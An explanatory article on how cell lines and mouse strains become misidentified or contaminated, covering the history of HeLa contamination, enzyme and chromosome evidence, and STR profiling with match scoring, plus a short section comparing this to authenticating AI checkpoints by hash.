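# Strain contamination, misidentification and authentication in the life sciences, and what they imply for AI model checkpoints

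## What it means for a strain, cell line or AI model to be misidentified

A cell line is a population of cells from one donor that laboratories keep growing in dishes over many generations. In 1961 the biologist Leonard Hayflick described a line called WISH, which he believed he had grown from the amniotic sac of his daughter Susan. *WISH (CVCL_1909)*, an entry in the public cell line database Cellosaurus, lists WISH as a derivative of HeLa, the cervical cancer line that George Gey and colleagues established in 1951 from a patient named Henrietta Lacks.

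Biologists call such a line misidentified, meaning that it does not come from the donor, species or strain its name indicates. Careful work does not protect against this, since two teams can run the same experiment on WISH, get the same answer, and both be wrong about the amnion. *Cell line authentication* (Souren, Fusenig and colleagues, 2022) describes data from known misidentified lines as reproducible but meaningless. Ralston and Haskayne, drawing on their work at two British testing companies, report in *Cell line authentication* (2026) that researchers still publish studies that treat WISH as amnion, even though reputable suppliers now state that it derives from HeLa.

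### How laboratories make and keep their stocks

To start a cell line, a technician breaks a piece of tissue down into single cells or small clumps and puts them in a dish with nutrient medium. The surviving cells divide until they crowd the dish. The technician then passages them, which means loosening them from the plastic, usually with the enzyme trypsin, and moving a fraction of them to fresh dishes. CellBank Australia's *WISH (HeLa derivative)* gives instructions to passage WISH cells when they cover 70–80% of the surface, and to split them between 1:2 and 1:10. A laboratory repeats this every few days while it keeps the line growing, and each time someone could pick up the wrong flask or carry a droplet from one culture into another.

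Laboratories freeze cells to stop them from changing. *Isolating and Validating Fibroblast-like Cells from the Skeletal Muscle*, a study of the Siamese crocodile, suspends about a million cells per millilitre in a mixture of serum and the solvent DMSO, cools them by 1 °C a minute to −80 °C, and then moves the vials into liquid nitrogen at −196 °C. The International Cell Line Authentication Committee (ICLAC) is a group of volunteer scientists who keep a register of false cell lines. Its *Making Cell Line Authentication Part of Everyday Cell Culture Practice* (2023) recommends freezing in tiers. A laboratory first freezes a master bank, which it uses only to make further banks. One master vial then supplies a working bank for experiments and distribution. Users may freeze their own vials but should not pass them on, even to a colleague at the next bench. Many people ignore this advice. Laboratories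 commonly get their lines from colleagues rather than from a repository, according to ICLAC's *Terms of Reference* (2022), and those lines rarely come with a test result.

A mouse strain is a population whose members share a defined genetic makeup, which breeders control through mating. *Guidelines for Nomenclature of Mouse and Rat Strains* (International Committee on Standardized Genetic Nomenclature for Mice, 2024) defines a strain as inbred if it has been mated brother to sister for at least 20 consecutive generations and all its members trace back to a single ancestral pair. It takes many generations because sibling mating removes genetic variation gradually. Siblings share parents, so their offspring often inherit two copies of the same ancestral stretch of DNA. In the long run, each generation of sibling mating removes about 19% of the remaining heterozygosity (sites where an animal's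 two copies differ), which leaves a little over 1% after 20 generations (0.81²⁰ ≈ 0.015). Researchers can then treat the animals as genetically identical for most purposes.

Mice of an inbred strain do not stay genetically identical, because new mutations keep arising. A colony that another laboratory breeds separately diverges from the original and becomes a substrain, and its name should gain a code for that laboratory. For example, C3H/HeH is a substrain that Harwell (H) derived from Heston's (He) substrain of C3H.

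### Five ways for a stock to go wrong

The simplest failure is a wrong label. *We were devastated* (Pasek and Gannon, 2017) recounts how Raymond Pasek and Maureen Gannon of Vanderbilt University retracted a 2016 physiology paper after they found that a colleague in another laboratory had supplied the wrong line of genetically modified mice, though nothing was wrong with the mice themselves. *Mislabeled Microbes Cause Two Retractions* (Yong) reports that two mislabelled samples of bacteria led to the retraction of two papers on plant immunity, one of them a highly cited article in *Science*.

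In cross-contamination, cells from another culture get into the stock. At first the flask holds a mixture. If the contaminating cells divide faster, they replace the original cells, and the line is then misidentified even though no one mixed up the labels. ICLAC's *Definitions* distinguishes replacement while scientists are still establishing a line, which leaves no authentic material, from replacement after distribution, when other laboratories may still hold authentic cells.

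Microbes can also contaminate a culture without changing whose cells it contains. The contaminants are usually mycoplasmas, bacteria that can measure less than a thousandth of a millimetre. They may pass through common cell-culture filters, as *An integrated workflow for Mycoplasma detection and removal from cell cultures* explains, and they lack the cell wall that common antibiotics attack. In *Effects and Eradication of Mycoplasma Contamination on Patient-derived Colorectal Cancer Organoid Cultures*, Dayanidhi, Watlington and colleagues (2023) compared infected and clean versions of organoids, small three-dimensional cultures that they had grown from patients' bowel tumours. Both versions came from the right patient, but the clean ones gave a growth signal at least five times higher. In each of four lines, the infected and clean versions responded differently to at least one of three standard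 chemotherapy drugs, though only one line differed on all three. The team had cleaned the organoids by growing them as tumours in mice and then returning them to the dish. It acknowledges that this step selects among the cells, so mycoplasma may not account for the whole difference.

Drift is change in a correctly labelled stock through mutation and selection. The standard example is MCF-7, a breast cancer line that laboratories have used for over 40 years. *The secret lives of cancer cell lines* describes a comparison of 27 separately kept versions, all of them genuine MCF-7. Sequencing of 447 genes showed that only 35% of the protein-altering small mutations were present in all 27 versions, while 29% occurred in just one. The researchers also tested 321 compounds, and almost 75% of those that worked on some versions had no effect on others, according to *Multilevel classification framework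 for breast cancer cell selection*.

Finally, a line can come from the stated donor but have its tissue, cell type or disease recorded incorrectly. ICLAC calls such a line misclassified rather than misidentified. Researchers choose a line for exactly those attributes, and a DNA match with the donor will not expose the mistake. Records of correct material also contain less serious errors. *Rapid detection of low‐level HeLa cell contamination in cell culture* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) dates the origin of HeLa to 1952, a year later than Souren and colleagues do, though probably no experiment depends on that year.

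### How a few cells take over a culture

A contaminating cell line can replace the original if it divides faster. Hadi, Bankoglu and Stopper (2022), in *Genotoxicity of pyrrolizidine alkaloids in metabolically inactive human cervical cancer HeLa cells*, grew HeLa together with HepG2, a human liver cancer line, and reported doubling times of 20 hours for HeLa and 40 hours for HepG2.

Suppose a pipette carries 100 HeLa cells into a flask of one million HepG2 cells. With unlimited room, after *t* hours there would be 100 × 2^(*t*/20) HeLa cells and 1,000,000 × 2^(*t*/40) HepG2 cells. The ratio of HeLa to HepG2 cells would be 0.0001 × 2^(*t*/40), which doubles every 40 hours and so rises 64-fold every ten days.

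| Day | HeLa cells per HepG2 cell | HeLa share of the culture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.0064 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 30 | 26 | 96% |
| 40 | 1,678 | 99.9% |

HeLa cells become the majority on day 22. Passaging does not slow them down, because a split discards both kinds of cell in proportion and leaves their ratio unchanged. At the very start, though, chance can remove the contamination. If a flask contains one stray HeLa cell and a technician discards nine tenths of the culture, that cell will usually go with it.

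Real cultures may not follow this timetable. Hadi and colleagues seeded 40,000 HeLa cells with 150,000 HepG2 cells, and the HeLa share rose from 21% at seeding to 32% at harvest. The formula predicts 38–48% for an experiment of two to three days. The shortfall is unsurprising because freshly seeded cells need time to settle, the HeLa cells were growing in the other line's medium, and part of the experiment used a drug that stops cells from dividing. The rise itself was expected, and the team had chosen its starting numbers to keep HeLa from overgrowing the culture before the experiment ended.

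The process is dangerous because people notice it so late. When Lin and colleagues mixed 1% HeLa into three stomach cancer lines, they could not recognise the contamination under a microscope, and HeLa gradually outgrew the original cells with repeated passaging. Using the idealised figures above, a culture goes from 1% to 50% HeLa in eleven days.

Selection within a cell line follows the same arithmetic, but more slowly. If the descendants of a mutant HepG2 cell double every 38 hours instead of 40, the ratio of mutant to ordinary cells doubles about every 32 days. A mutant that starts as one cell in 10,000 then makes up half the culture after about fourteen months. The culture would still match the donor's DNA, because no foreign cell has entered the flask. This is one reason to go back to frozen vials instead of passaging a culture indefinitely.

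### Identifier, provenance and authentication

People who ask whether a stock is the right one often confuse its name, its history and its test results. The name, or identifier, may be a word such as WISH or a code such as RRID:CVCL_1909. An RRID (Research Resource Identifier) is a unique, permanent code that authors can cite in papers. Provenance is the documented history of the stock from its origin to its use. Authentication means testing the material itself against a trusted reference. For human cells, the test is usually an STR profile, which records the lengths of short repeated stretches of DNA at a set of sites.

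The WISH cell line has a unique RRID, five repositories list it in their catalogues, and anyone who looks up the RRID will find the warning about HeLa contamination. A researcher can still cite the line correctly while mistakenly treating its cells as amnion cells. Provenance records would not necessarily have helped either, because even an unbroken record from today's vial back to Hayflick's laboratory could not reveal a swap that happened before the record began.

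An authentication test shows only whether a sample matches its reference. The DNA profile of a WISH vial should match the profile in the WISH entry of Cellosaurus, because the repositories that supplied that profile hold the same HeLa derivative. Such a match shows that the vial contains the line known as WISH. To find out that the line is not what Hayflick thought, someone has to compare it with HeLa or with tissue from the supposed donor. Sometimes no reference is available. Ralston and Haskayne report that 7% of the samples clients sent for authentication in 2025 belonged to lines with no public STR profile, so the laboratory could record a profile but not authenticate the cells.

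A contaminated stock can also pass a test. In the same report, a sample labelled CHP-212 matched the reference for that line at 83%, enough under the usual rules to count as related. The sample also had extra DNA peaks, which further analysis traced to a second human line, NCI-H1299, mixed in with the CHP-212 cells.

Conversely, a line can behave as expected and still be misidentified. ICLAC notes that a line called Chang liver is HeLa, despite reports that it produces liver-specific markers. Behaviour varies with growth conditions and the number of passages, so ICLAC insists on genetic tests.

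An identifier can be correct but too coarse. "C57BL/6" names a family of mouse substrains, and without the laboratory code that follows it, a reader cannot tell whether a paper used C57BL/6J or C57BL/6N. The experimenter may have used the intended animals, but other researchers would not know from the paper which substrain to order.

Cells can differ even when their name, history and test results all agree. *Genetic variability in a frozen batch of MCF-7 cells* (Kleensang, Vantangoli and colleagues, 2016) describes how two laboratories, at Brown University and Johns Hopkins University, bought MCF-7 cells under one catalogue number and from the same frozen lot. Both used the same protocols, and all nine STR markers matched the supplier's reference. The Brown cells multiplied in response to the hormone estradiol, while the Hopkins cells showed no significant increase. When the laboratories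 exchanged cells, each set of cells behaved as it had before. A genome-wide comparison found that most of the genetic differences were already present in vials from the lot that neither laboratory had thawed. Authentication had confirmed the donor and ruled out significant cross-contamination, but it could not show that two vials would behave alike.

ICLAC's members therefore review both test data and provenance, such as the source of the sample, before they declare a line false and add it to the register (ICLAC, *Did you notice the name change?*).

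### The counterpart in AI research

In AI research the stock is a file, such as a checkpoint or a dataset. A checkpoint stores a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, as they were at one moment. A dataset is a collection of examples on which researchers train or test a model. Many users never hold the checkpoint and instead send text to an endpoint, a web address through which a provider runs a named model. A model organism of misalignment, the counterpart of a laboratory mouse, is an AI model that researchers deliberately train to show an unwanted behaviour so that they can study it. If they publish a checkpoint under the name in their paper, anyone building on the work needs to know whether it is the file used in the study. The name on the download page is an identifier, and the training logs are provenance. Authentication would mean testing the file, for instance by comparing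 its hash with one the researchers recorded at the time of the experiment. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if any bit changes. Digital copies can be exact and do not mutate in storage, so a matching hash is stronger evidence of identity than any test in a cell bank. But the comparison works only if someone recorded the original hash, and users of an endpoint cannot make it because they see only the model's outputs.

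## How HeLa cells were found in other cell lines

WISH is one of many cell lines that turned out to be HeLa. Biologists worked this out in the 1960s and 1970s, before DNA profiling, by inferring each culture's origin from a few of its enzymes and the shapes of its chromosomes. Other biologists disputed their conclusions for years.

### A cell line that anyone could have

In February 1951 Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman with cervical cancer, had an operation at the Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. Her surgeon, Howard Jones, took a sample of the tumour and gave it to George Gey's laboratory, as Nott recounts in *HeLa Cell Line*. Lacks never consented to research on her cells. Doctors at the time often took samples without telling the patient, especially in public wards. She died later that year, and her family received none of the money that others made from the HeLa line.

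Until then, human cells had survived in the laboratory for a few weeks at most. Gey's assistant Mary Kubicek put the tumour cells in a home-made medium of chicken heart fluid, calf embryo extract and blood from a human umbilical cord, and they kept dividing. Gey gave vials to colleagues and anyone else who asked. In 1953 Tuskegee University in Alabama set up a cell factory to supply HeLa to Jonas Salk, who was developing a polio vaccine, and to other laboratories. Stocks also passed informally between laboratories, often in thermos flasks wrapped in newspaper, according to *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification*. Nobody had agreed on standard names or quarantine procedures, and many researchers did not use sterile technique.

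Over the next fifteen years, other groups reported their own permanent lines from liver, intestine, throat and other tissues. Many of these groups probably kept HeLa in the same room.

### Gartler's survey

Stanley Gartler, a geneticist at the University of Washington, came across the contamination by accident while trying to study human genetics in cultured cells, which required lines from different people. He recalls in *2016 Victor A. McKusick Leadership Award* (Gartler, 2017) that he collected permanent lines that seemed independent and quickly found that their genetic markers were all alike.

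Accounts differ on how many lines he tested. The UW Department of Medicine's *Faculty spotlight* (2018) gives 18, collected in 1965. Nardone's *Eradication of Cross-Contaminated Cell Lines* also gives 18, reported at a conference in 1966. *Persistence of Phosphoglucomutase (PGM) Polymorphism in Long-Term Lymphoid Lines*, by Conover, Hathaway and colleagues, gives 20, citing his 1967 and 1968 papers. He may have added two lines after the talk. The argument holds for either number, and the calculations below use 18.

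Gartler's most useful marker was G6PD (glucose-6-phosphate dehydrogenase), an enzyme that cells use to process sugar. Its two common forms, A and B, differ in a single amino acid, which gives type A slightly more negative charge and makes it move further through a gel under a voltage. To tell the forms apart, a technician bursts the cells by freezing and thawing them, puts the extract in a slab of starch gel, applies a voltage, and then adds a stain that colours the gel wherever the enzyme is active. His second marker, PGM1, is one of several forms of the enzyme phosphoglucomutase. People inherit version 1 of PGM1, version 2 or both.

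Cell banks already tested their lines for species. The American Type Culture Collection (ATCC), a repository in Maryland, had done this mainly with antibodies, which can distinguish human cells from mouse cells but not one person's cells from another's. G6PD type could sometimes distinguish cells from different people. Type A occurs only in people of African descent, and in only about 30% of them, according to Montes de Oca, Macy and Shannon, in *Isoenzyme Characterization of Animal Cell Cultures*.

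All of Gartler's lines had type A G6PD and type 1 PGM1. So did HeLa. Yet many of the lines had supposedly come from white donors. Lab Manager's *Pseudoscience Is Stripped of Its Mask* picks out five of them as potentially useful models of human tissue, and they became the best-known members of the early list:

| Cell line | What researchers thought it was | Cellosaurus code |
|---|---|---|
| KB | Cancer of the mouth and throat | CVCL_0372 |
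| HEp-2 | Cancer of the larynx | CVCL_1906 |
| Chang liver | Normal liver | CVCL_0238 |
| INT 407 | Normal intestine | CVCL_1907 |
| WISH | Normal amnion | CVCL_1909 |

### How unlikely was the coincidence?

Gartler's inference depends on two premises: a cell's enzyme type does not change in culture, and type A is uncommon among the people who supposedly donated the cells. If both are true and each line came from a different person, the chance of finding type A in every line is the product of the chances for each one.

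If every donor was Black, which is the assumption most favorable to the people who had established the lines, each line would have a 30% chance of being type A. The chance that all 18 would be type A is then 0.3¹⁸, or about one in 2.6 billion. If only one donor in ten was Black, the chance falls to 3% for each line and to about 4 in 10²⁸ for all 18. PGM1 is much weaker evidence because type 1 is common, occurring in 23 of the 28 lines that Conover and colleagues tested. At that frequency, 18 unrelated lines would all share it about 3% of the time.

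So the lines could not all be independent. The calculation alone does not identify HeLa as the common source, but Gartler also had circumstantial evidence that it was. HeLa had the right enzyme types, it was the first permanent human line, and laboratories around the world were growing it. Another type A line could in principle have been the source, but it would have needed to be almost as widespread.

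Nobody saw the contamination happen. Gartler later told an audience that a single HeLa cell landing in a dish was enough to take it over, and WSU News describes cells travelling on lab coats and shoes and through ventilation systems. Dirty pipettes and shared bottles of medium seem at least as likely a route as ventilation, and would have carried more cells at a time.

### Could culture itself have changed the enzymes?

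A critic could accept the arithmetic but dispute the premise that enzyme types are stable. Cells change a great deal when they become a permanent line, and many end up with an abnormal number of chromosomes. If that process also switched G6PD from type B to type A, or gave type A cells an advantage, every permanent line would be type A without contamination.

Some of the early data fitted this theory fairly well. When Montes de Oca and colleagues tested the ATCC's 34 human lines in 1969, they found type A in 24 and type B in 10. All 24 type A lines were permanent and had abnormal chromosome numbers. The type B lines had normal or nearly normal chromosomes, and nearly all seemed to have a limited lifespan. The one possible exception, RPMI 2650, was still type B after more than 100 passages. It was a useful counterexample to the theory, but it was a single line and its chromosomes were close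 to normal.

Conover and colleagues looked at PGM1 instead. Their 28 lines, grown from white blood cells, had been in culture for 12 to 36 months, and all three PGM1 types were still present among them. The team got fresh blood from three of the donors, and each sample matched that donor's cultured cells. This showed that long culture does not push every line towards type 1. It did not fully answer the critic's objection, because these lines had normal chromosomes and grew floating in liquid, whereas Gartler's had abnormal chromosomes and grew attached to a surface. Conover and colleagues acknowledged that selection for type 1 might have occurred in lines like his.

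*Stability of Polymorphic Enzyme Phenotypes in Human Tumor Cell Lines* (Wright, Daniels and Fogh, 1979) summarises Gartler's own stability tests. In 100 patients, tumours had the same G6PD and PGM1 types as normal tissue, so becoming cancerous did not change the enzyme types. Skin cultures kept their donors' types. Three years of growth did not change the enzymes, nor did drugs, X-rays or infection with mycoplasma or a virus.

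The best evidence against the rival theory came from a paper meant to show that HeLa contamination was limited. In *Absence of HeLa cell contamination in 169 cell lines*, Fogh, Wright and Loveless (1977) typed 192 lines that they and other laboratories had established from human tumours, and found type B in 169 (88%). If permanent growth turned cells into type A, hardly any of these lines should have been type B. The survey therefore supported Gartler's reasoning about his own lines, but it contradicted his broader conclusion that every other permanent human line was HeLa, which he says the pattern had made "obvious" to him.

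The remaining 23 lines were type A. Three came from Black donors, which makes the result unsurprising, and the team doubted that the other 20 would all prove to be HeLa. That doubt was partly justified, because *Distinction of seventy-one cultured human tumor cell lines by polymorphic enzyme analysis*, a later enzyme survey, reports a non-HeLa type A line from a white donor. Type A in a supposedly white donor's cells is therefore a strong reason to suspect HeLa, but not quite proof. Still, one such exception does little to explain why 18 out of 18 lines were type A.

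Wright and colleagues then tested stability with a larger set of enzymes. They compared 12 tumours with normal tissue of the same kind from the same patients, and all 57 results matched. They also compared lines from the same patient that had been grown separately, in one case for a combined 239 passages, and all 95 results matched.

A woman who carries both forms of G6PD can have a tumour with only one. The gene for G6PD is on the X chromosome, and each cell in a woman's body uses only one of its two X chromosomes, so a tumour that grows from a single cell has only that cell's type. In *Genetic characteristics of the HeLa cell*, Hsu, Schacter and colleagues inferred from Lacks's husband and children that she carried both forms, although HeLa makes only type A. Her blood would therefore have seemed not to match the cell line.

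### Nelson-Rees and the chromosomes

A type B result can rule out HeLa, but a line with a type A result may have come from another Black donor. Walter Nelson-Rees found stronger evidence in the chromosomes. According to the University of California Academic Senate, he co-directed a cell bank in Oakland, California, that the National Cancer Institute funded to store, characterise and distribute cell lines. His team treated chromosomes with the enzyme trypsin and stained them with a dye called Giemsa, which produces dark and light bands. HeLa's chromosomes have broken and rejoined in unusual ways, and the bands make the rearranged ones, called marker chromosomes, recognisable.

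Nelson-Rees and Flandermeyer (1976), in *HeLa cultures defined*, set out four criteria. They argued that a culture should count as HeLa, whatever its label, if it has:

1. type A G6PD
2. type 1 phosphoglucomutase at two separate genes, PGM1 and PGM3
3. no Y chromosome
4. the set of banded marker chromosomes present in known HeLa cells

The first three mainly serve to rule HeLa out. A culture with type B G6PD or a Y chromosome is not HeLa, but many genuine tumour lines from Black women would satisfy all three. Most of the positive evidence that a culture is HeLa therefore has to come from the marker chromosomes.

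Wright and colleagues thought that identifying HeLa by marker chromosomes had a weakness. Certain rearrangements occur repeatedly in particular kinds of cancer, so two patients' tumours can share a marker by chance, and nobody knew how often this happened. They cite a Black woman with breast cancer whose cells had markers resembling HeLa's. A line grown from those cells might have been dismissed as HeLa if researchers had not also examined cells taken directly from her body. Two of the 15 enzymes tested then distinguished both the patient and the line from HeLa. Geneticists have measured how common each enzyme type is in the population, so researchers can calculate the odds of a chance match, which they cannot do with marker chromosomes.

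O'Brien, Kleiner and colleagues had already built a test on this principle in *Enzyme polymorphisms as genetic signatures in human cell cultures* (1977). They typed seven enzymes and calculated that a match on all seven gives at least 95% confidence that two cultures are the same line. Of the 351 possible pairs among 27 commonly used lines, only one was indistinguishable. Like the DNA profiles that later replaced it, the test could compare any two human lines, whether or not either was HeLa.

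Nelson-Rees published his results as lists of named lines. Nardone describes the first major list, which appeared in *Science* in June 1974 and covered twenty cultures. Nine of them had both type A G6PD and HeLa marker chromosomes. Two of the HeLa cultures, HBT-3 and HBT-39B, were supposed to be breast cancer cells and were widely used in breast cancer research. Another, HEK, was supposed to be embryonic kidney cells. The 1976 paper added eleven more lines. By the time Nelson-Rees retired, he and his colleagues had concluded that more than 80 lines were cross-contaminated, according to the Society for In Vitro Biology (SIVB).

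Cells other than HeLa also contaminated cell lines. Gertrude Buehring, who worked down the hall from Nelson-Rees, told KQED that news of another contaminated line seemed to come every day, and that some supposedly human lines turned out to be mouse cells.

### How researchers responded

Before the 1966 conference, Gartler told his colleague Herschel Roman, a yeast geneticist, what he planned to talk about. Roman said people would laugh him out of the hall. Gartler padded the talk with unrelated topics, which interested hardly anyone. Nobody laughed, but he thought some of the audience would have liked to throw him out. Nardone describes the reactions as ranging from disbelief to acceptance. Some people evidently took the warning seriously, because Gartler spent a fair amount of time after the meeting checking other researchers' cultures.

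The ATCC also checked its human cell lines, and Montes de Oca and colleagues had the results ready by May 1969. They wrote that the results confirmed Gartler's measurements and were so far consistent with his interpretation. Within three years of Gartler's talk, a major repository had published evidence that many of its human lines might be HeLa. This seems to have changed very little for most users. Nelson-Rees recalled that none of the 25 papers he published between 1970 and 1974 "caused a stir".

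Nelson-Rees's 1974 list of cell lines contaminated with HeLa caused a reaction, probably because it named lines that well-funded cancer programmes were using. Barbara Culliton wrote in the same issue of *Science* that if Nelson-Rees was right, many people might have wasted a lot of time and money.

After that the dispute became personal. O'Brien, who had helped to develop the seven-enzyme test, later recalled in *PNAS* that discussion lost "any semblance of civility". Each contaminated line was associated with a lead researcher, whose reputation suffered even if the mix-up had happened elsewhere. O'Brien valued the discredited research, which was spread over hundreds of papers, at well over 10 million dollars. Researchers resisted the findings partly to protect their reputations, but they also had some reasonable grounds for doubt, at least until the stability of the enzymes was well established.

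In 1981, Nelson-Rees and six co-authors reported in *Nature* that four cultures supposed to come from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, did not. None was HeLa. Three were identical and came from an unidentified person. The fourth came from an owl monkey, and its chromosomes matched those of a monkey line that the supplier of the four cultures also kept. Nardone writes that one journalist's account of the affair used words such as "forgery" and "fraud". In the same year, *Nature* accused Nelson-Rees of vigilantism.

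Nelson-Rees left science at about this time. SIVB dates his retirement to 1980 and calls it premature, while O'Brien dates it to 1981 and calls it abrupt. Discover's *The Dirty Little Secret of Cancer Research* says that exposing contaminated lines ended his career. *Henrietta Lacks, HeLa cells, and cell culture contamination* (2009), which he wrote with Brendan Lucey and Grover Hutchins, is more restrained and describes the debate as "not harmonious". SIVB gave him a lifetime achievement award in 2004.

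Gartler fared much better than Nelson-Rees. He had warned about the contamination once and then gone back to genetics, whereas Nelson-Rees kept naming contaminated lines for years. Gartler became president of the American Society of Human Genetics in 1987 and died in May 2026 at 102, according to UCLA's *Remembering Stanley Gartler*. Researchers still publish papers that use several of the lines on the early list under their old descriptions.

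### Why these cases give no general rate

These investigations showed that particular stocks were misidentified, but other stocks with the same name could still be authentic. SIVB counts 34 lines that people first thought were entirely cross-contaminated but for which authentic stocks exist.

These surveys also do not establish how common contamination was. The proportion of type A lines was 100% in Gartler's survey, 71% at the ATCC and 12% among the tumour lines that Fogh and colleagues tested. Much of the difference must come from which lines each group chose. Gartler collected well-known permanent lines that had circulated for years alongside HeLa. The ATCC's total includes HeLa itself, which is correctly labelled, and the short-lived cultures that HeLa had not overgrown. Fogh and colleagues drew on a much larger set of tumour lines. None of the three percentages covers contamination by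 lines other than HeLa. Wright and colleagues mention a group of type B lines that had contaminated one another, and a search for HeLa would not have detected this.

Lists of bad lines can't give a contamination rate, because they leave out the lines that passed. Nardone reports that Nelson-Rees found 279 contaminated cultures from 45 laboratories. The register that ICLAC now keeps had 529 entries in October 2019, and HeLa was the contaminant in 118 of them, according to *Characterization of a new case of XMLV (Bxv1) contamination*. The register grows whenever someone tests a line and finds a mistake, so a longer list may mean more contamination or just more testing. Estimating a rate requires testing every line in a defined collection, including those that nobody suspects.

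## How a DNA profile identifies a cell line, and what it misses

To check every line in a collection, laboratories need a test that can tell any two donors apart. Enzymes vary too little between people for that, and only specialists could read HeLa's marker chromosomes. Laboratories now use short tandem repeat (STR) profiling, which comes from forensic science. An STR is a place in the genome where a short DNA sequence, such as GATA, repeats several times in a row. The number of repeats at each place, or locus, varies widely between people. Someone might inherit 10 repeats from one parent and 11 from the other at a locus called D7S820, and a cell line from that person should have the same two numbers. Geneticists call each version of a locus an allele.

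The standard for authenticating human cell lines is ASN-0002. Its current edition, ATCC's *Authentication Of Human Cell Lines* (2022), makes only editorial changes to a 2021 revision. Almeida, Cole and Plant (2016), in *Standards for Cell Line Authentication and Beyond*, write that the standard's working group chose short tandem repeats (STRs) because forensic scientists had already worked on them extensively. The Assay Guidance Manual, a free handbook from the US National Institutes of Health, explains the method to researchers who have to interpret the results. Testing a culture now costs under €40 and takes half a day, according to *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification*.

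### From cells to a list of numbers

A technician extracts DNA from the culture and puts about a nanogram of it in a tube with primers, short pieces of DNA that attach on either side of each repeat. A polymerase chain reaction (PCR) then makes many copies of the stretch between each pair of primers. One primer in each pair carries a fluorescent dye, and a single reaction can copy all the loci.

The technician next runs the copies through a capillary under a voltage. Shorter copies travel faster, and a detector records each length as a peak. The instrument measures length to within about half a DNA letter, which is enough to distinguish alleles that usually differ by four. Software compares the peaks with a ladder, a mixture of common alleles of known length, and converts each peak to a number of repeats. An allele numbered 9.3 has nine full repeats and three extra letters. Each run also includes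 a sample with a known profile, to check that the numbers are right, and a tube with no DNA, to check that nothing has contaminated the chemicals.

Some peaks are artefacts. The copying enzyme sometimes slips and produces a small "stutter" peak, usually one repeat shorter than the real allele. Laboratories set a minimum peak height to exclude noise, but this threshold can also exclude the weak peaks of a contaminating cell line.

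Cancer cells often lose pieces of chromosomes, so a donor with alleles 10 and 11 may give rise to a line with only 11. A forensic laboratory would record that single peak as 11,11, assuming the person inherited the same allele twice. For cell lines, the Assay Guidance Manual recommends recording the 11 only once, because the peak doesn't show whether the cells have lost an allele.

Kits also test amelogenin, a gene with slightly different lengths on the X and Y chromosomes. In one large collection, about 45% of the lines that supposedly came from men had no Y version. The standard therefore leaves amelogenin out of the match score, although a Y version in a supposedly female line is still a warning.

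### Scoring the match

The analyst compares the sample with a reference profile, ideally from the donor's own tissue but usually from a database. There are two main formulas:

- Tanabe score = 2 × shared alleles / (alleles in sample + alleles in reference)
- Masters (vs. reference) score = shared alleles / alleles in reference

The Tanabe and Masters (vs. reference) scores use only loci that gave a result in both profiles. Any allele that appears in just one profile lowers the Tanabe score. Extra alleles in the sample do not affect the Masters (vs. reference) score, because it divides by the number of alleles in the reference. The original Masters formula divides by the number of alleles in the sample.

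The usual threshold for a match is 80%. Capes-Davis, Reid and colleagues (2013), in *Match criteria for human cell line authentication*, tested it on 2,279 profiles from four cell banks. They sorted 1,157 of these into 369 sets, each from a single donor. In 362 sets (98%), every profile matched the set's reference at 80% or more on the original Masters formula. Only 189 sets had identical profiles throughout, so requiring a perfect match would have rejected many genuine lines. None of the team's 49,224 comparisons between lines from different donors reached 80%, and all but 40 were below 50%. The 98% may be slightly too high, because the team partly relied on similar profiles to decide which lines were related, but the gap between same-donor and different-donor matches is still very wide.

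That study used eight loci plus amelogenin. Other researchers argued that eight were too few, and the 2021 revision raised the minimum to 13. The chance that two unrelated people share a full profile is about one in 100 million with eight loci and between one and three in 10¹⁵ with 13. In a database of 10,000 profiles, which makes about 50 million pairs, the chance of at least one coincidental match is roughly 40% with eight loci and negligible with 13. These odds are for exact matches between samples of normal DNA, so accepting an 80% match is less safe than they imply.

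Published guidance differs on where the uncertain range begins and ends. The Assay Guidance Manual and *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification* both describe the standard's rule for 13 loci but give different lower limits. A difference in the edition of the standard cannot explain this, because the 2022 changes were editorial. ATCC's *Understanding the matching algorithm* (2015) and the help page for Cellosaurus' *CLASTR*, a free tool for searching STR profiles, use stricter bands. The CLASTR figures below are for Tanabe scores.

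| Guidance | Same donor | Uncertain | Different donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assay Guidance Manual | 80% or more | 70–79% | Below 70% |
| *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification* | 80% or more | 60–79% | Below 60% |
| ATCC | 90% or more | 80–90% | Not stated |
| Cellosaurus | 90% or more | 80–90% | Below 80% |

### How a contaminated culture passed

The contaminated CHP-212 culture that Ralston and Haskayne describe scored 83%, which is a match under the first two sets of rules and uncertain under the others. CHP-212 is a line from a neuroblastoma, a childhood nerve cancer. The laboratory got results at 16 loci, not counting amelogenin. At six of them the sample and the reference were identical. At the other ten the sample had all the reference alleles and at least one more:

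| Locus | Sample | CHP-212 reference | NCI-H1299 reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| D5S818 | 10, 11, 12 | 10, 12 | 11 |
| D13S317 | 8, 12, 13 | 8, 13 | 12 |
| D7S820 | 10, 11 | 11 | 10 |
| D16S539 | 12, 13 | 13 | 12, 13 |
| vWA | 15, 16, 18 | 15, 18 | 16, 18 |
| D21S11 | 27, 29, 32.2 | 27, 29 | 32.2 |
| Penta E | 5, 11, 15 | 5, 15 | 11 |
| Penta D | 9, 10, 13 | 9, 10 | 13 |
| D8S1179 | 10, 11, 13 | 11, 13 | 10, 13 |
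| D2S1338 | 22, 23, 24, 25 | 22, 25 | 23, 24 |

Across all 16 loci, the sample had 38 alleles, including all 27 found in the reference. The Tanabe score is therefore 2 × 27 / (38 + 27) = 54/65, or 83%.

A mixture can pass because it still contains the expected cells. If a sample has all *R* reference alleles and *E* extra ones, its Tanabe score is 2*R* / (2*R* + *E*), which stays at 80% or above as long as *E* is no more than half of *R*. This culture had 11 extra alleles, and with 27 reference alleles it could have had 13 and still passed. The two lines also share nine alleles at these loci, which made the contamination less visible.

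The analysts were suspicious despite the score because the sample had three or four alleles at eight loci, and a normal cell has at most two at each locus. They extracted the DNA again and got the same profile. They also ruled out contamination from other samples in the run and from staff.

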